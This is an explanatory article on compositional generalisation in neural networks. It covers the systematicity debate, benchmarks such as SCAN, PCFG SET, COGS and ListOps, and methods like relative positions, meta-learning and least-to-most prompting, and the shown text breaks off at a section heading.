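# Compositional generalisation in neural networks: why combining learned skills in deeper structures is hard

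## What does it mean for a neural network to combine skills?

Compositional generalisation is the ability to combine known skills in ways that did not appear in training. A neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights, can master two operations separately and still fail when it has to apply one to the result of the other. The subject began in the 1980s as a dispute about whether such networks could model the human mind. It now also concerns language models, the large networks behind chatbots, because many of the tasks people give them, such as calculations with brackets, proofs and programs, consist of small operations nested inside larger ones.

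Suppose the function g collapses runs of a repeated letter in a string, so it turns aab into ab, and the function f puts a pair of marks around each letter, so it turns ab into «a»«b». The request f(g(aab)) applies f to the output of g, so the right answer is «a»«b». Someone who knows both functions still has to produce the intermediate string ab and apply f to that instead of the original. Leaving out g or applying the two functions in the wrong order gives «a»«a»«b».

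Both functions come from a set of 25 that Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with eight billion weights, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not guess from a name what a function did. After reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) on single functions only, the model was right about 90% of the time on single functions and less than 25% of the time on pairs. If errors in the individual steps were the only problem, it should get about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs right, assuming that an intermediate string is no harder to process than a fresh one. Most of the shortfall therefore needs another explanation.

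Saying that a network "knows" a function means only that it usually returns the right output. Each of the 25 functions is an atomic skill, an operation that a study treats as a single step. In a composite task, one atomic skill needs the output of another as its input. Composite tasks can involve facts as well as strings. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested models on four two-step tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author from the book's title. In cases where the model got every step right when asked separately, the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, still got 39% of the combined questions wrong.

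### Compositionality and systematicity

The expectation that knowing the parts should be enough to understand the whole comes from the study of language. The principle of compositionality, in its standard form, holds that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Compositionality*, 2004). Arithmetic notation fits the principle perfectly, because anyone who knows the numerals, signs and brackets can work out 7×(12−5) without having seen it before. English fits it less well, since knowing "kick" and "bucket" doesn't help someone understand "kick the bucket".

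The principle of compositionality is about languages, and it puts little constraint on how a speaker or a network handles them. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositionality decomposed* that even a list giving each whole expression a separate meaning technically satisfies the principle. Systematicity is a stronger property, and it applies to the speaker. A systematic speaker who can handle some combinations of known parts can also handle related ones.

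In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn introduced the term "systematicity" and built on it the best-known argument against connectionism, the research programme that modelled the mind as a network of simple connected units. They observed that anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English from a phrase book might be able to say only one of these, because a learner can memorise any page of a phrase book without the others. The natural explanation for why real speakers don't have this gap is that they build sentences from parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, then a speaker who can form the first sentence can also form the second, provided that "loves" means the same in both.

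Fodor and Pylyshyn then applied the same argument to thoughts. A person who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the mental representations of both thoughts must contain the same parts in different positions. A connectionist network, as they described it, has no such parts. One unit or pattern of units stands for the first thought and another stands for the second, and nothing in the design connects them, so training could as easily give the network one thought as both. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where psychology describes it, though a symbol-manipulating mind might still run on one.

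The argument is more about explanation and guarantees than test scores. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could handle all four without error by storing them as a list, but the list would not explain why every speaker of the language knows all four sentences rather than just three.

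Connectionists had several answers. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected the premise, because connectionists had already made numerous attempts to represent structure in networks. Paul Smolensky's scheme is the clearest case. It gives one vector (a list of numbers) to each role, such as lover and beloved, and one to each filler, such as John and the girl. An operation known as the tensor product, written ⊗, binds a filler to its role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. The thought that John loves the girl then becomes

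John ⊗ lover + girl ⊗ beloved

and exchanging the two fillers gives the thought that the girl loves John, out of the same ingredients. Fodor and Pylyshyn had a rejoinder ready for any success of this kind, namely that such a network merely implements a symbolic system. David Chalmers objected that the original argument proves too much. As Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, recount, it rests on features that all networks share, including those that implement a symbolic system, so it would imply that these lack systematicity as well, and nobody believes that.

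The dispute continues. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that modern networks, judged by the same standards as people, come close enough to human performance to undermine the case for symbols in the mind. They concede that a misspelling or a change in capitalisation can still alter a language model's behaviour, and add that people aren't perfectly systematic either. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that even when networks behave systematically, this doesn't meet the 1988 demand for an explanation. If nothing in a network's design guarantees systematicity, experimenters can at least expect that how systematic it is will depend heavily on its training.

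### Three kinds of novelty

Whether a network has generalised depends on what was new in the test. Suppose a network has trained only on three-number arithmetic expressions shaped like (2+3)×4 or 9−6÷2.

The problem (8+5)×7 offers new inputs in a known structure. A network that solves it did not memorise the answer, but it may still be unable to combine operations in new ways. Benchmarks can unintentionally consist largely of such problems. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) analysed a well-known test in which a network must infer the rules of a small artificial language from a few examples. Of the 200 test languages, 178 used a set of three rule forms that had already occurred together in training. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, scored 95.2% on that test,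 but it failed on chains of two rules even when it could answer both parts correctly.

The problem 5×(9−2) still has three numbers, and its signs all occur in training, but it puts a difference inside a product, which the network has never seen. Solving it requires recombination, which means arranging known skills in a new way at a problem size seen in training. SCAN, a test by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, includes problems of this sort. For example, a network must obey the command "jump twice" after learning "jump" and "twice" in other contexts.

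The problem ((2+3)×4−6)÷7 needs four operations, but no training problem needed more than two. Solving it requires length generalisation, the ability to solve problems with more steps or operands than any in training. Because each operation works on the result of the one before, it also requires depth generalisation, which is length generalisation to problems whose extra steps are nested. Networks can fail at length generalisation for reasons that have little to do with composition. Willkomm and colleagues trained networks on outputs of at most eight tokens, then asked for longer ones. The networks almost always stopped after the eighth token, even when given a correct beginning.

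Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested recombination and length generalisation separately. In their task, Countdown, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, given 4, 3, 2 and 2 and the target 16, it could answer 2×2×3+4. They trained models on puzzles with three and four numbers. To test recombination, they removed the pattern A/B+C and all its four-number extensions from the training data, then checked whether the trained models produced them. To test length generalisation, they used puzzles with five and six numbers.

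### Size and depth

The number of operands does not settle how deeply a problem is nested. An expression tree shows the difference. It is a diagram of a calculation in which each branching point is an operation and each leaf an input. Here are the trees for (A+B)×(C+D), on the left, and A/(B−C/D), on the right:

```
        ×                     ÷
      /   \                 /   \
     +     +               A     −
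    / \   / \                   / \
   A   B C   D                 B   ÷
                                  / \
                                 C   D
```

Both expressions have four operands and three operations. Depth is the largest number of operations on any path from an input to the final result. On the left, every input passes through two operations, a sum and then the product, so the depth is 2. On the right, C and D pass through a division, a subtraction and a second division, so the depth is 3. The two sums on the left can be done in either order, but on the right each operation after the first needs the result of the previous one.

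Combining n operands with two-input operations takes n − 1 operations. The depth can range from log₂ n, rounded up, to n − 1. For four operands the depth is 2 or 3, but for eight it can be anything from 3 to 7, so two problems of equal length can have very different depths. A chain such as f(g(x)) is a tree with no branches, and its depth is the number of functions.

Trees of equal size and depth can still differ in shape. The tree for A/(B−C/D) is right-heavy because the larger part of the expression is in the second operand. The tree for (A−B/C)/D has the same four operands and the same depth of 3, but it is left-heavy. The tree for (A+B)×(C+D) is balanced.

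Depth complicates the boundary between recombination and length generalisation. If a network had trained only on balanced four-number expressions, A/(B−C/D) would count as recombination by its size but would be deeper than anything in training. Depth can also depend on how an expression is written, since the same sum has depth 3 as ((A+B)+C)+D but depth 2 as (A+B)+(C+D). Park and colleagues therefore convert each answer to a standard form before classifying it, so that expressions that differ only by such rearrangements count as one pattern.

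### What authors mean by "compositional"

The word "compositional" covers several of these tests, and authors seldom warn that others use it differently. Park and colleagues reserve "compositional generalization" for recombination within the sizes seen in training, and complain that earlier evaluations conflate it with length generalization. Yuan and colleagues also apply the word to deeper nesting, training on pairs of functions and testing on three or more. *Composition-RL* (2026) uses it for depth too, with chains of mathematics problems in which each problem needs the answer to the one before it. The model trains on chains of two and is tested on chains of three. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) tests recombination at the same depth, training a model on A(B(s)) and B(C(s)) and testing it on A(C(s)). The "compositional" part of *OMEGA* (2025) trains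 a model on two mathematical skills in isolation and then tests it on problems that need both.

Older vocabulary adds to the confusion. In *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization*, Li (2022) notes that "systematic" and "compositional" generalisation often mean the same thing. Hupkes and colleagues call their test of recombination "systematicity" and their test of length generalisation "productivity". Willkomm and colleagues, by contrast, treat recombination as something a network can do without having learned the rules, so one group may report a result as compositional success while another takes it as evidence that composition is missing. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether a training method "produces compositional generalisation" even when their data don't conflict. Checking what the training contained and how the test went beyond it often resolves the dispute.

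### How a language model writes and learns an answer

Most of the language models in these experiments are autoregressive, which means they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each conditioned on those before it. Given the question, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. In a transformer, as Russin and colleagues explain, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the text draw selectively on information from other positions. The text passes through a fixed number of layers before each new token appears, which limits the computation available for each token. The order of writing also matters. In A/(B−C/D), for example, the model writes the first division sign before the bracketed expression that A is divided by.

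Chain of thought consists of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. Given f(g(aab)), a model might first write that g(aab) is ab, then apply f to the ab it has written. The text serves as a memory, and the model does another round of computation for each token it adds. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) cites proofs that this enlarges the range of functions a transformer can compute. However, a mistake in one written step spoils every step that uses it. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested models on four two-step tasks, counting how often each model failed a combination whose individual steps it could do. GPT-4o, which answered directly, failed 49% of these combinations, while o4-mini, a model of the same generation that reasons first, failed 18%. Both models are proprietary, so the cause of the difference is hard to establish. For a comparable pair from DeepSeek,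 the drop was smaller, from 41% to 31%.

Common training methods in this field differ in whose answers a model learns from and how they treat wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers token by token. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) does the same with the model's own sampled answers, after a checker removes the incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning (RL) also uses the model's own attempts, but it learns from failures too, raising the probability of attempts that earn more reward and lowering that of the others. If a model tries f(g(aab)) eight times and succeeds twice, RFT trains only on the two successes, while RL makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. Many of the RL experiments use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. The reward can be very sparse. In *RL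 Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, it depends only on whether the final answer is right, so it doesn't show which step of a failed attempt went wrong. Some studies combine methods. Yuan and colleagues first used RFT to teach their 25 functions, sampling answers with the definitions in view and deleting the definitions before training, then compared RL with further RFT on pairs of functions.

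Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that gets a problem right on 5% of its tries has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.95³²) of succeeding at least once in 32 independent tries. Researchers use large values of k to test whether a model could already solve a problem before some round of training, even if rarely, or whether the training added the ability. Pass@k gives little information about reliability, and Park and colleagues also report the share of problems on which all 32 answers are correct. A model with a 5% success rate would score almost zero on that measure.

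## How did sequence models fail on new combinations of known words, and what repaired them?

The argument about systematicity was about thirty years old when Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned it into a test for modern networks. They built SCAN, an artificial language of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, the command

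jump opposite left after walk around left

has the answer

LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP

"Around left" means turning left and then acting, repeated four times. "Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting. "After" means the second half of the command is carried out first. The vocabulary has 13 words, and anyone who knows what they mean can work out every command.

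### The three SCAN splits

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which dominated machine translation at the time. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of it in a vector. One network read the command and a second wrote the actions. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations on several splits of the data into training and test sets. Each split determined what was new in the test.

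On the random split, the best network trained on 80% of all commands and got 99.8% of the rest right. With only 4% of the commands in training, accuracy was still about 93%. But little in this test was new. Even with 2% of the commands in training, every test phrase without "and" or "after" had also appeared in training, eight times on average.

For the length split, the networks trained on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and were tested on the other 3,920, which need between 24 and 48. The best network got 20.8% right, almost entirely on the shortest test sequences. When the experimenters forced this network to write the correct number of actions, its accuracy rose to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point had caused many of the errors. Even then, accuracy fell from about 96% at 24 actions to 23% at 48. Some test commands also combined phrases in new ways. For example, "Jump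 around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" needs 25 actions, and no training command joined two phrases of those kinds.

The new-verb split is the closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. In training, "jump" appeared only on its own, while the other verbs appeared in both simple and complex commands. The test used commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". The best network got 1.2% of them right.

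The same experiment with "turn left" as the new command gave 90.3% accuracy, probably because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP appears only in the answer to "jump". In the network that Lake and Baroni examined, the vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", but the vector for "jump" was unlike that of any other training command.

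The test may have been unfair, since nothing in training showed that "jump" was a verb like the others. Lake and Baroni therefore added a few longer commands containing "jump" to the training data. Adding eight raised accuracy to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. A learner with a general rule for "twice" would not have needed so many examples. One network could also carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

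### High scores without composition

A good score on SCAN is weaker evidence of compositional generalisation than it seemed. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Jump to better conclusions* that a network can translate a SCAN command phrase by phrase, without using its earlier output. To test whether phrase-by-phrase translation was enough, they removed the connections that feed a network's previous output back into it.

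The cut networks still scored 100% on the random split. On "turn left" they did better than the intact ones, with one type of recurrent network rising from 59% to 91% and another from 81% to 92%. A method that amounts to moving a pointer along the command and translating as it goes can therefore pass a test meant to require composition.

Bastings and colleagues then reversed the task to create NACS, in which the network is given the actions and has to write a command that would produce them. Four left turns in a row could correctly be written as "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", so the network has to keep track of which one it has begun. On the random split of NACS, the cut networks fell to between 51% and 61%, while the intact ones with the same design stayed at 99.8%. On "turn left", the cut networks scored below 20% and the intact ones around 50%. No network got more than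 0.3% of the "jump" commands right.

The same experiments also showed how much results depend on training. Bastings and colleagues set aside some examples to decide when to stop training, and they used attention in most of their networks. With eight added "jump" commands, their networks scored between 88% and 99% on SCAN, compared with 38.3% for Lake and Baroni's. A success or failure on SCAN was hard to interpret on its own.

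### The five tests of Hupkes and colleagues

Hupkes and colleagues responded to this kind of ambiguity by testing several properties separately. Their task, PCFG SET, asks a network to carry out nested operations on strings of symbols. For example, the input

append swap F G H , repeat I J

has the answer H G F I J I J. The function "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, "repeat" writes a string twice, and "append" joins two strings. Hupkes and colleagues generated about 100,000 examples, with lengths and depths that match those of English sentences, and trained three kinds of network on them. The first was an LSTM, a recurrent network with a more durable memory. The second was a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring items through filters that slide along the sequence. The third was a transformer.

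| Test | Question | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | Is the answer right on examples like those in training? | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | Is it right for pairs of functions that never occurred together in training? | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | Is it right for nine or more functions after training on at most eight? | 30% | 31% | 50% |
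| Substitutivity, common synonym | Does the answer stay the same when a synonym replaces a function's name? | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, rare synonym | Does it stay the same if training showed the synonym only in one-function examples? | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | Does it stay the same when the network has to work step by step? | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | How often does the network apply the general rule to an exception? | 68% | 79% | 88% |

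The first three rows give accuracy. The substitutivity and localism rows give consistency, which is how often two answers from the same network agree, whether or not they are correct. For the overgeneralisation row, Hupkes and colleagues gave four pairs of functions an irregular meaning in a small number of training examples. The score is how often a network wrongly gave the regular answer, measured at the point in training where it did this most. The high scores reflect errors, but they also show that all three kinds of network learned general rules, because a network that only memorised examples would not make this mistake.

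The localism test gives the most information about how the networks reach their answers. The experimenters gave a network the innermost operation alone, put its answer back into the expression, and continued outwards until they had a final string. They then compared this string with the same network's output for the whole expression at once. A network that works from the inside out should give the same answer both ways, but the two answers matched only about half the time.

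Most of the disagreements arose when an intermediate string grew beyond five symbols, the length of the longest input string in training. For instance, a network might correctly answer "reverse echo A B C D E" but fail on "reverse A B C D E E", which is what the first problem becomes once "echo" has repeated the last symbol. Hupkes and colleagues suspect that the networks learned "reverse echo" as a single operation. That would also explain the drop on the systematicity test, because learning one pair as a single operation doesn't help with a pair that never occurred in training. A correct answer to a composite task therefore doesn't prove that the network combined separate operations.

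### CFQ and COGS

SCAN and PCFG SET have simple artificial grammars, so other researchers built tests closer to ordinary English. In CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a network translates a question such as "Was M0 a director and producer of M1" into a database query. CFQ's hardest splits use similar individual words and grammar rules in training and test but combine them as differently as possible. Standard transformers scored about 20% on these splits.

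In *COGS* (2020), Kim and Linzen tested whether models could translate English sentences into logical formulas that express their meaning. The benchmark has 21 types of test, 18 of them lexical. A lexical test uses a familiar sentence pattern but includes a word that appeared in training only in a different role, such as a noun that had been a subject but never an object. The other three types require new sentence structures, including deeper nesting. Kim and Linzen found that increasing the number of training examples for each word tested in a new role from one to 100 improved results, but only on the lexical tests. Their transformer got 35% of the whole test right.

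### Relative positions and longer training

Some of these failures came from how researchers had set up the networks. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) observed in *The Devil is in the Detail* that earlier experimenters had mostly copied their settings from machine translation. Csordás and his colleagues changed a few of these settings and trained the transformers again.

One change was to encode word order with relative positions instead of absolute ones. Attention by itself ignores order, so a transformer needs extra information about each word's position. The usual method gives each word a vector for its absolute position, such as first or second. If every training output ends by the 22nd position, the network learns to stop there. Relative positions encode how far apart two words are, which means the same thing anywhere in a sequence.

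Relative positions raised the transformer's accuracy on SCAN's original length split from 0% to 20%. The rest of the problem was recombination. The split limits training examples to 22 actions, which removes whole combinations of phrases from training, and 80% of the test commands contain one of them. Csordás and colleagues raised the limit to 26 actions, which restored combinations to training but still left longer sequences for the test. Their best transformer then reached 100%, while the same design with absolute positions got 21%. Relative positions therefore fixed the length problem in SCAN but helped much less with new combinations.

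The best transformer also used the same weights in every layer, so an operation learned in one layer was available in all of them. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, and an operation learned in an early layer may not be available in a later one. If training shows "swap" only before "repeat", such a network may be unable to do them in the other order.

Relative positional encoding, shared weights and longer training raised a transformer's accuracy on PCFG SET from 72% to 96% for systematicity and from 50% to 85% for productivity. Longer training explains a good part of this. An ordinary transformer reached 87% for systematicity and 65% for productivity after about 237 passes through the training data, compared with the 25 passes Hupkes and colleagues had used. Hupkes and colleagues were right to warn against treating their scores as general facts about the three designs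 they tested.

On COGS, networks failed mainly because of early stopping, the practice of ending training when the score on held-out examples no longer improves. The held-out examples resembled the training examples, and networks soon got nearly all of them right, so training stopped while accuracy on new combinations was still rising. Letting the original program run longer raised the COGS score from 35% to 65%, and other adjustments brought it to 81%. The original set-up was also so unstable that changing the random seed from 1 to 2 produced a score of 2.5%. Ordinary test examples did not reveal these problems, because good and bad versions alike scored close to 100% on them.

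On CFQ's hardest splits, by contrast, average accuracy rose only from 19% to 20%. The test examples in these splits differ from the training examples in their combinations more than in length, so the small gain is consistent with the result on SCAN's original length split.

### Practice at learning new words

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, returned to the new-verb problem with a different training method, meta-learning for compositionality. It trains a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks called episodes. Each episode gives the network some study examples, then tests it on a new combination of their words. The meanings of the words change from one episode to the next, so memorising that "walk" produces WALK is useless. The network has to infer each word's meaning in that episode from the study examples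 and apply it in a longer command.

Meta-learning almost completely solved the new-verb split. An ordinary transformer of the same design got 99.27% of the commands with "jump" wrong, while the meta-learned one got 0.22% wrong. Errors on COGS's lexical tests fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. These results show that an ordinary design can acquire systematicity through training, but the design itself doesn't guarantee it, as Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded it should.

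They also compared the network with people. Twenty-five participants studied 14 examples in an invented language, where "dax" might mean a red circle and "dax fep" three red circles, and then interpreted ten new phrases. People gave the rule-based answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. Many of the network's errors resembled people's, partly because its training had deliberately included the kinds of errors people make.

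The headline figures are less clear about whether the network can handle outputs longer than those it trained on. It answered 77.8% of the longer problems correctly, against 72.5% for human participants, but "longer" here means longer than the study examples in that episode. The training episodes included outputs of up to eight symbols, so an answer could be longer than every study example without being longer than the outputs in training. On SCAN's length split, where the outputs are longer than those in training, the network got every command wrong. It also failed completely on the three COGS types that need new sentence structures.

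Lake and Baroni used absolute positions, so part of the failure on SCAN may come from the stopping problem that Csordás and colleagues described and that Willkomm and colleagues also saw in their meta-learned networks. But Lake and Baroni describe a broader limit. They say meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, but that meta-learning alone won't make a standard network generalise further. They leave open whether different training episodes could teach such a network to produce longer outputs.

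### Decomposition in the prompt

By 2022, large language models could attempt SCAN from a few examples in the prompt, without special training. On the length split, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, got only 16.7% right from plain examples and 16.2% with a chain of thought. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) raised accuracy to 99.7% by splitting the work into two stages.

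In the first stage, eight examples show the model how to break a command into shorter ones. From "look around right thrice and walk twice", it produces "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". In the second stage, fourteen examples show it how to translate commands, and it translates the shorter ones in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. When it reaches "look around right thrice", it already has the actions for "look around right" and only needs to apply "thrice". The model writes repetitions in shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, and a separate program expands them, so the model doesn't have to write out sequences of up to 48 actions.

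The gain also depended on the model, since the earlier code-davinci-001 reached only 60.7% with the same method. Even the best model made 13 errors on the length split. In one, it correctly worked out that "run around right" repeats a turn and a run four times, but when it applied "thrice" it produced nine repetitions instead of twelve. In seven others, it treated "after" as "and". In both kinds of error, the model had the right parts but combined them incorrectly.

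This differs from passing the original test, because Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translation examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN command and wrote the decomposition procedure themselves. The model's success rate was the same on every split, but the splits hardly differ with this prompt because no word is new to the model. The result does show that when a model can do the individual steps, a plan supplied by someone else can be enough for it to do the whole task.

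The method had to be extended for more realistic language. In SCAN, a phrase such as "walk twice" always has the same translation, but in CFQ a phrase's translation can depend on the rest of the sentence, so translating the pieces separately doesn't work. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) had the model analyse each sentence's grammar first. A program then picked worked examples with similar parts from a pool of 1,000, about 1% of the training data, and the model translated a series of increasingly complex sentences. This approach reached 95% on CFQ's hardest splits, where the transformers of Csordás and colleagues had averaged 20%, and 99.2% on COGS.

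### More data and larger networks

These repairs all rely on a special design, training scheme or prompt. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether plain networks would generalise to new combinations if given more data and more neurons. They used synthetic tasks because only these let them control exactly which combinations occur in training.

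Each of their tasks combines a few modules from a larger set. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, for example. A module is a matrix of numbers, written Θₖ for module k, and a task turns an input x into the output

Ω · ReLU(Σₖ zₖ Θₖ x)

Here zₖ is the strength of module k, the sum runs over the chosen modules, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final matrix that all tasks share. The network receives x and a description of which modules to use. It has to produce the right output for combinations missing from its training.

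With enough training combinations, larger networks did better on combinations left out of training. For sets of three modules out of 16, they reached scores between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. Scores were similar whether the description was a list of numbers, a sentence or a handful of examples. The number of combinations needed in training grew more slowly than the total number of combinations. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate all such tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while memorising every combination would take exponentially many. The proof doesn't establish that training will find such a network.

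The result depends on every module appearing in training and on no group of modules appearing only in isolation from the others. When Redhardt and colleagues broke either rule, generalisation got worse. It also dropped noticeably when some modules appeared only rarely. In SCAN's new-verb split, "jump" appears only in isolation. If the same conditions apply to SCAN, more data of the same kind shouldn't help, but a few dozen commands that combine "jump" with other words should. Lake and Baroni had observed this in 2018.

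There is a second reason to be cautious about applying this result to nested problems. In the formula above, all the chosen modules act on the same input x and the network adds up their effects, so no module needs the output of another. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about recombination, but not about composite tasks.

In other settings too, the kind of data matters more than the amount. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the two separately for image models and found that a greater variety of combinations helped, while more data alone did not. For CFQ, *-CFQ* (2020) reports that larger training sets kept improving the results, but new combinations remained difficult at every size. Larger models did not reliably help either, at least among the language models of 2022. According to *A Survey on Compositional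 Generalization in Applications* (2023), Qiu and colleagues found that fine-tuning bigger models on tasks like CFQ generally did not improve results and sometimes made them worse. Giving the models examples in the prompt worked better as they grew, but they still performed worse than smaller fine-tuned models.

### Exposure during pretraining

A language model's success on the new-verb split, or on the lexical tests of COGS, might come from earlier training on the supposedly new combinations. Its training data includes a large part of the web, where phrases like "jump twice", "jump left" and "jump around" are common. Lake and Baroni avoided this problem by training their networks from scratch on only the examples they chose, so "jump twice" could be new.

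There is good evidence that this happens. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) describes an experiment that replaced words in such tests with ones that had not occurred in pretraining. The accuracy of pretrained models dropped drastically, while networks without pretraining did about as well as before. This confirmed an earlier finding by Kim and colleagues. If the models had relied only on a general ability to combine words, changing the vocabulary should have made little difference.

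Exposure to the words cannot be the whole explanation, though. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, took models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, and fine-tuned them on SCAN and COGS. They generalised significantly better than models without pretraining, even though both benchmarks are in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the results worse. Models seem to learn something from language and code that transfers beyond particular words, perhaps through experience with phrases inside other phrases.

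A model may also have seen the benchmark in training, since the complete SCAN data are on a public website. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the success of least-to-most prompting, because the same model scored only about 16% with ordinary prompts, and memorised answers should have raised that score too. For most other high scores by pretrained models, no such comparison is available, so we can't tell from the score alone how much of the combining the model had to do itself.

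To study composition in language models, experimenters therefore have to control where the models' skills come from. Yuan and colleagues did this by teaching a model functions with meaningless names.

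## What happens when the nesting is deeper than in training?

SCAN commands have very little nesting, because a command joins at most two phrases and no phrase contains another of its own kind. Arithmetic expressions, logical formulas and English clauses can contain others of their own kind to any depth, so an experimenter can always test a network one level deeper than it was trained on. Whether the network succeeds depends on whether it learned an operation that works at any level or a separate routine for each level in its training data.

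### Networks built as trees

One way to make an operation work at any level is to build the expression tree into the network. A tree-structured network receives an expression together with its tree and computes a vector for each branching point, starting with the innermost. The simplest version uses the rule

p = tanh(W · [x₁; x₂; x₃] + b)

x₁ and x₃ are the vectors for the two operands, x₂ is the vector for the operator, and the semicolons show that these vectors are joined end to end. W and b hold the learned weights, tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1, and p is the vector for the whole expression. For 5−(2+3), the network combines the vectors for 2, + and 3 into one vector, then combines that vector with those for 5 and −. The network uses the same weights at every level, so a deeper expression only requires repeating the same computation more times.

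Bowman, Manning and Potts (2015), in *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures*, tested how much worse a sequence network does than networks that are given the tree structure of their input. Each network had to decide which of seven logical relations, such as equivalence or contradiction, held between two formulas made from six variables and the connectives "and", "or" and "not". Three kinds of tree network received the brackets as a tree, while an LSTM read them as ordinary symbols. The training formulas had at most three, four or six connectives, depending on the experiment, and the test formulas had up to twelve.

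The tree networks did better than the LSTM in every experiment. After training on formulas with up to four connectives, the LSTM's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points from formulas with four connectives to formulas with five, while no tree network's fell by more than 4.4. After training on up to six, the LSTM's drop was 3 points, so a sequence network can learn to use brackets if its training data contains enough of them. The experiments measured the size of a formula by its number of connectives, rather than how deeply they were nested.

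Nested sums and differences gave a similar result. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017), the training expressions had up to seven numbers and the test expressions up to nine, which raises the greatest possible depth from 6 to 8. Six of eight tree networks identified with 98% to 99% accuracy which of two expressions was larger, or whether they were equal. The other two did no better than chance. A GRU, a type of recurrent network, had to output an expression's value. Its error grew slowly with length, and it generalised less well than the best tree network.

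The GRU also did much worse on right-heavy expressions than on left-heavy ones, while the tree network had trouble with depth in either direction. In a left-heavy expression such as ((9−4)−3)−1, each minus sign applies only to the next number, but in a right-heavy one such as 9−(4−(3−1)), a minus sign before a bracket reverses the signs inside it. To see what the GRU was computing, Hupkes and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict quantities from its internal state. Across 5,000 nine-number expressions, the predictions for a running total had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values, compared with 0.52 for the results of the inner brackets. The network had apparently learned to handle most nested expressions without working out the inner brackets first, which is possible because brackets around sums and differences can be removed by adjusting the signs, as when 10−(5+3) becomes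 10−5−3.

The operations that Nangia and Bowman (2018) chose for *ListOps* mostly rule out this shortcut. A typical problem is

[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0]

and its answer is 9. The other operations are the median and the last digit of the sum. A sequence network has to remember every list it has begun and not yet finished, so the load on its memory grows with depth. A tree network handles one list at a time. A tree-structured LSTM that received the correct trees got 98.7% right, while an ordinary LSTM with vectors eight times as long got 74.4%. The average depth was 9.6, counted on trees that also split each list item by item. But training and test problems came from the same range of depths, so ListOps is a test of nesting in general rather than of going deeper.

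Real sentences don't come with their trees, so a network has to find them itself. Two networks that tried this scored only 64.8% and 61.0% on ListOps, and separate runs of the same design produced trees that matched each other hardly more than random trees would. About a year later, *Ordered Memory* (2019) described a network that got 99.9% of ListOps right and found exactly the reference trees without being given them.

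### Deeper sentences in COGS and SLOG

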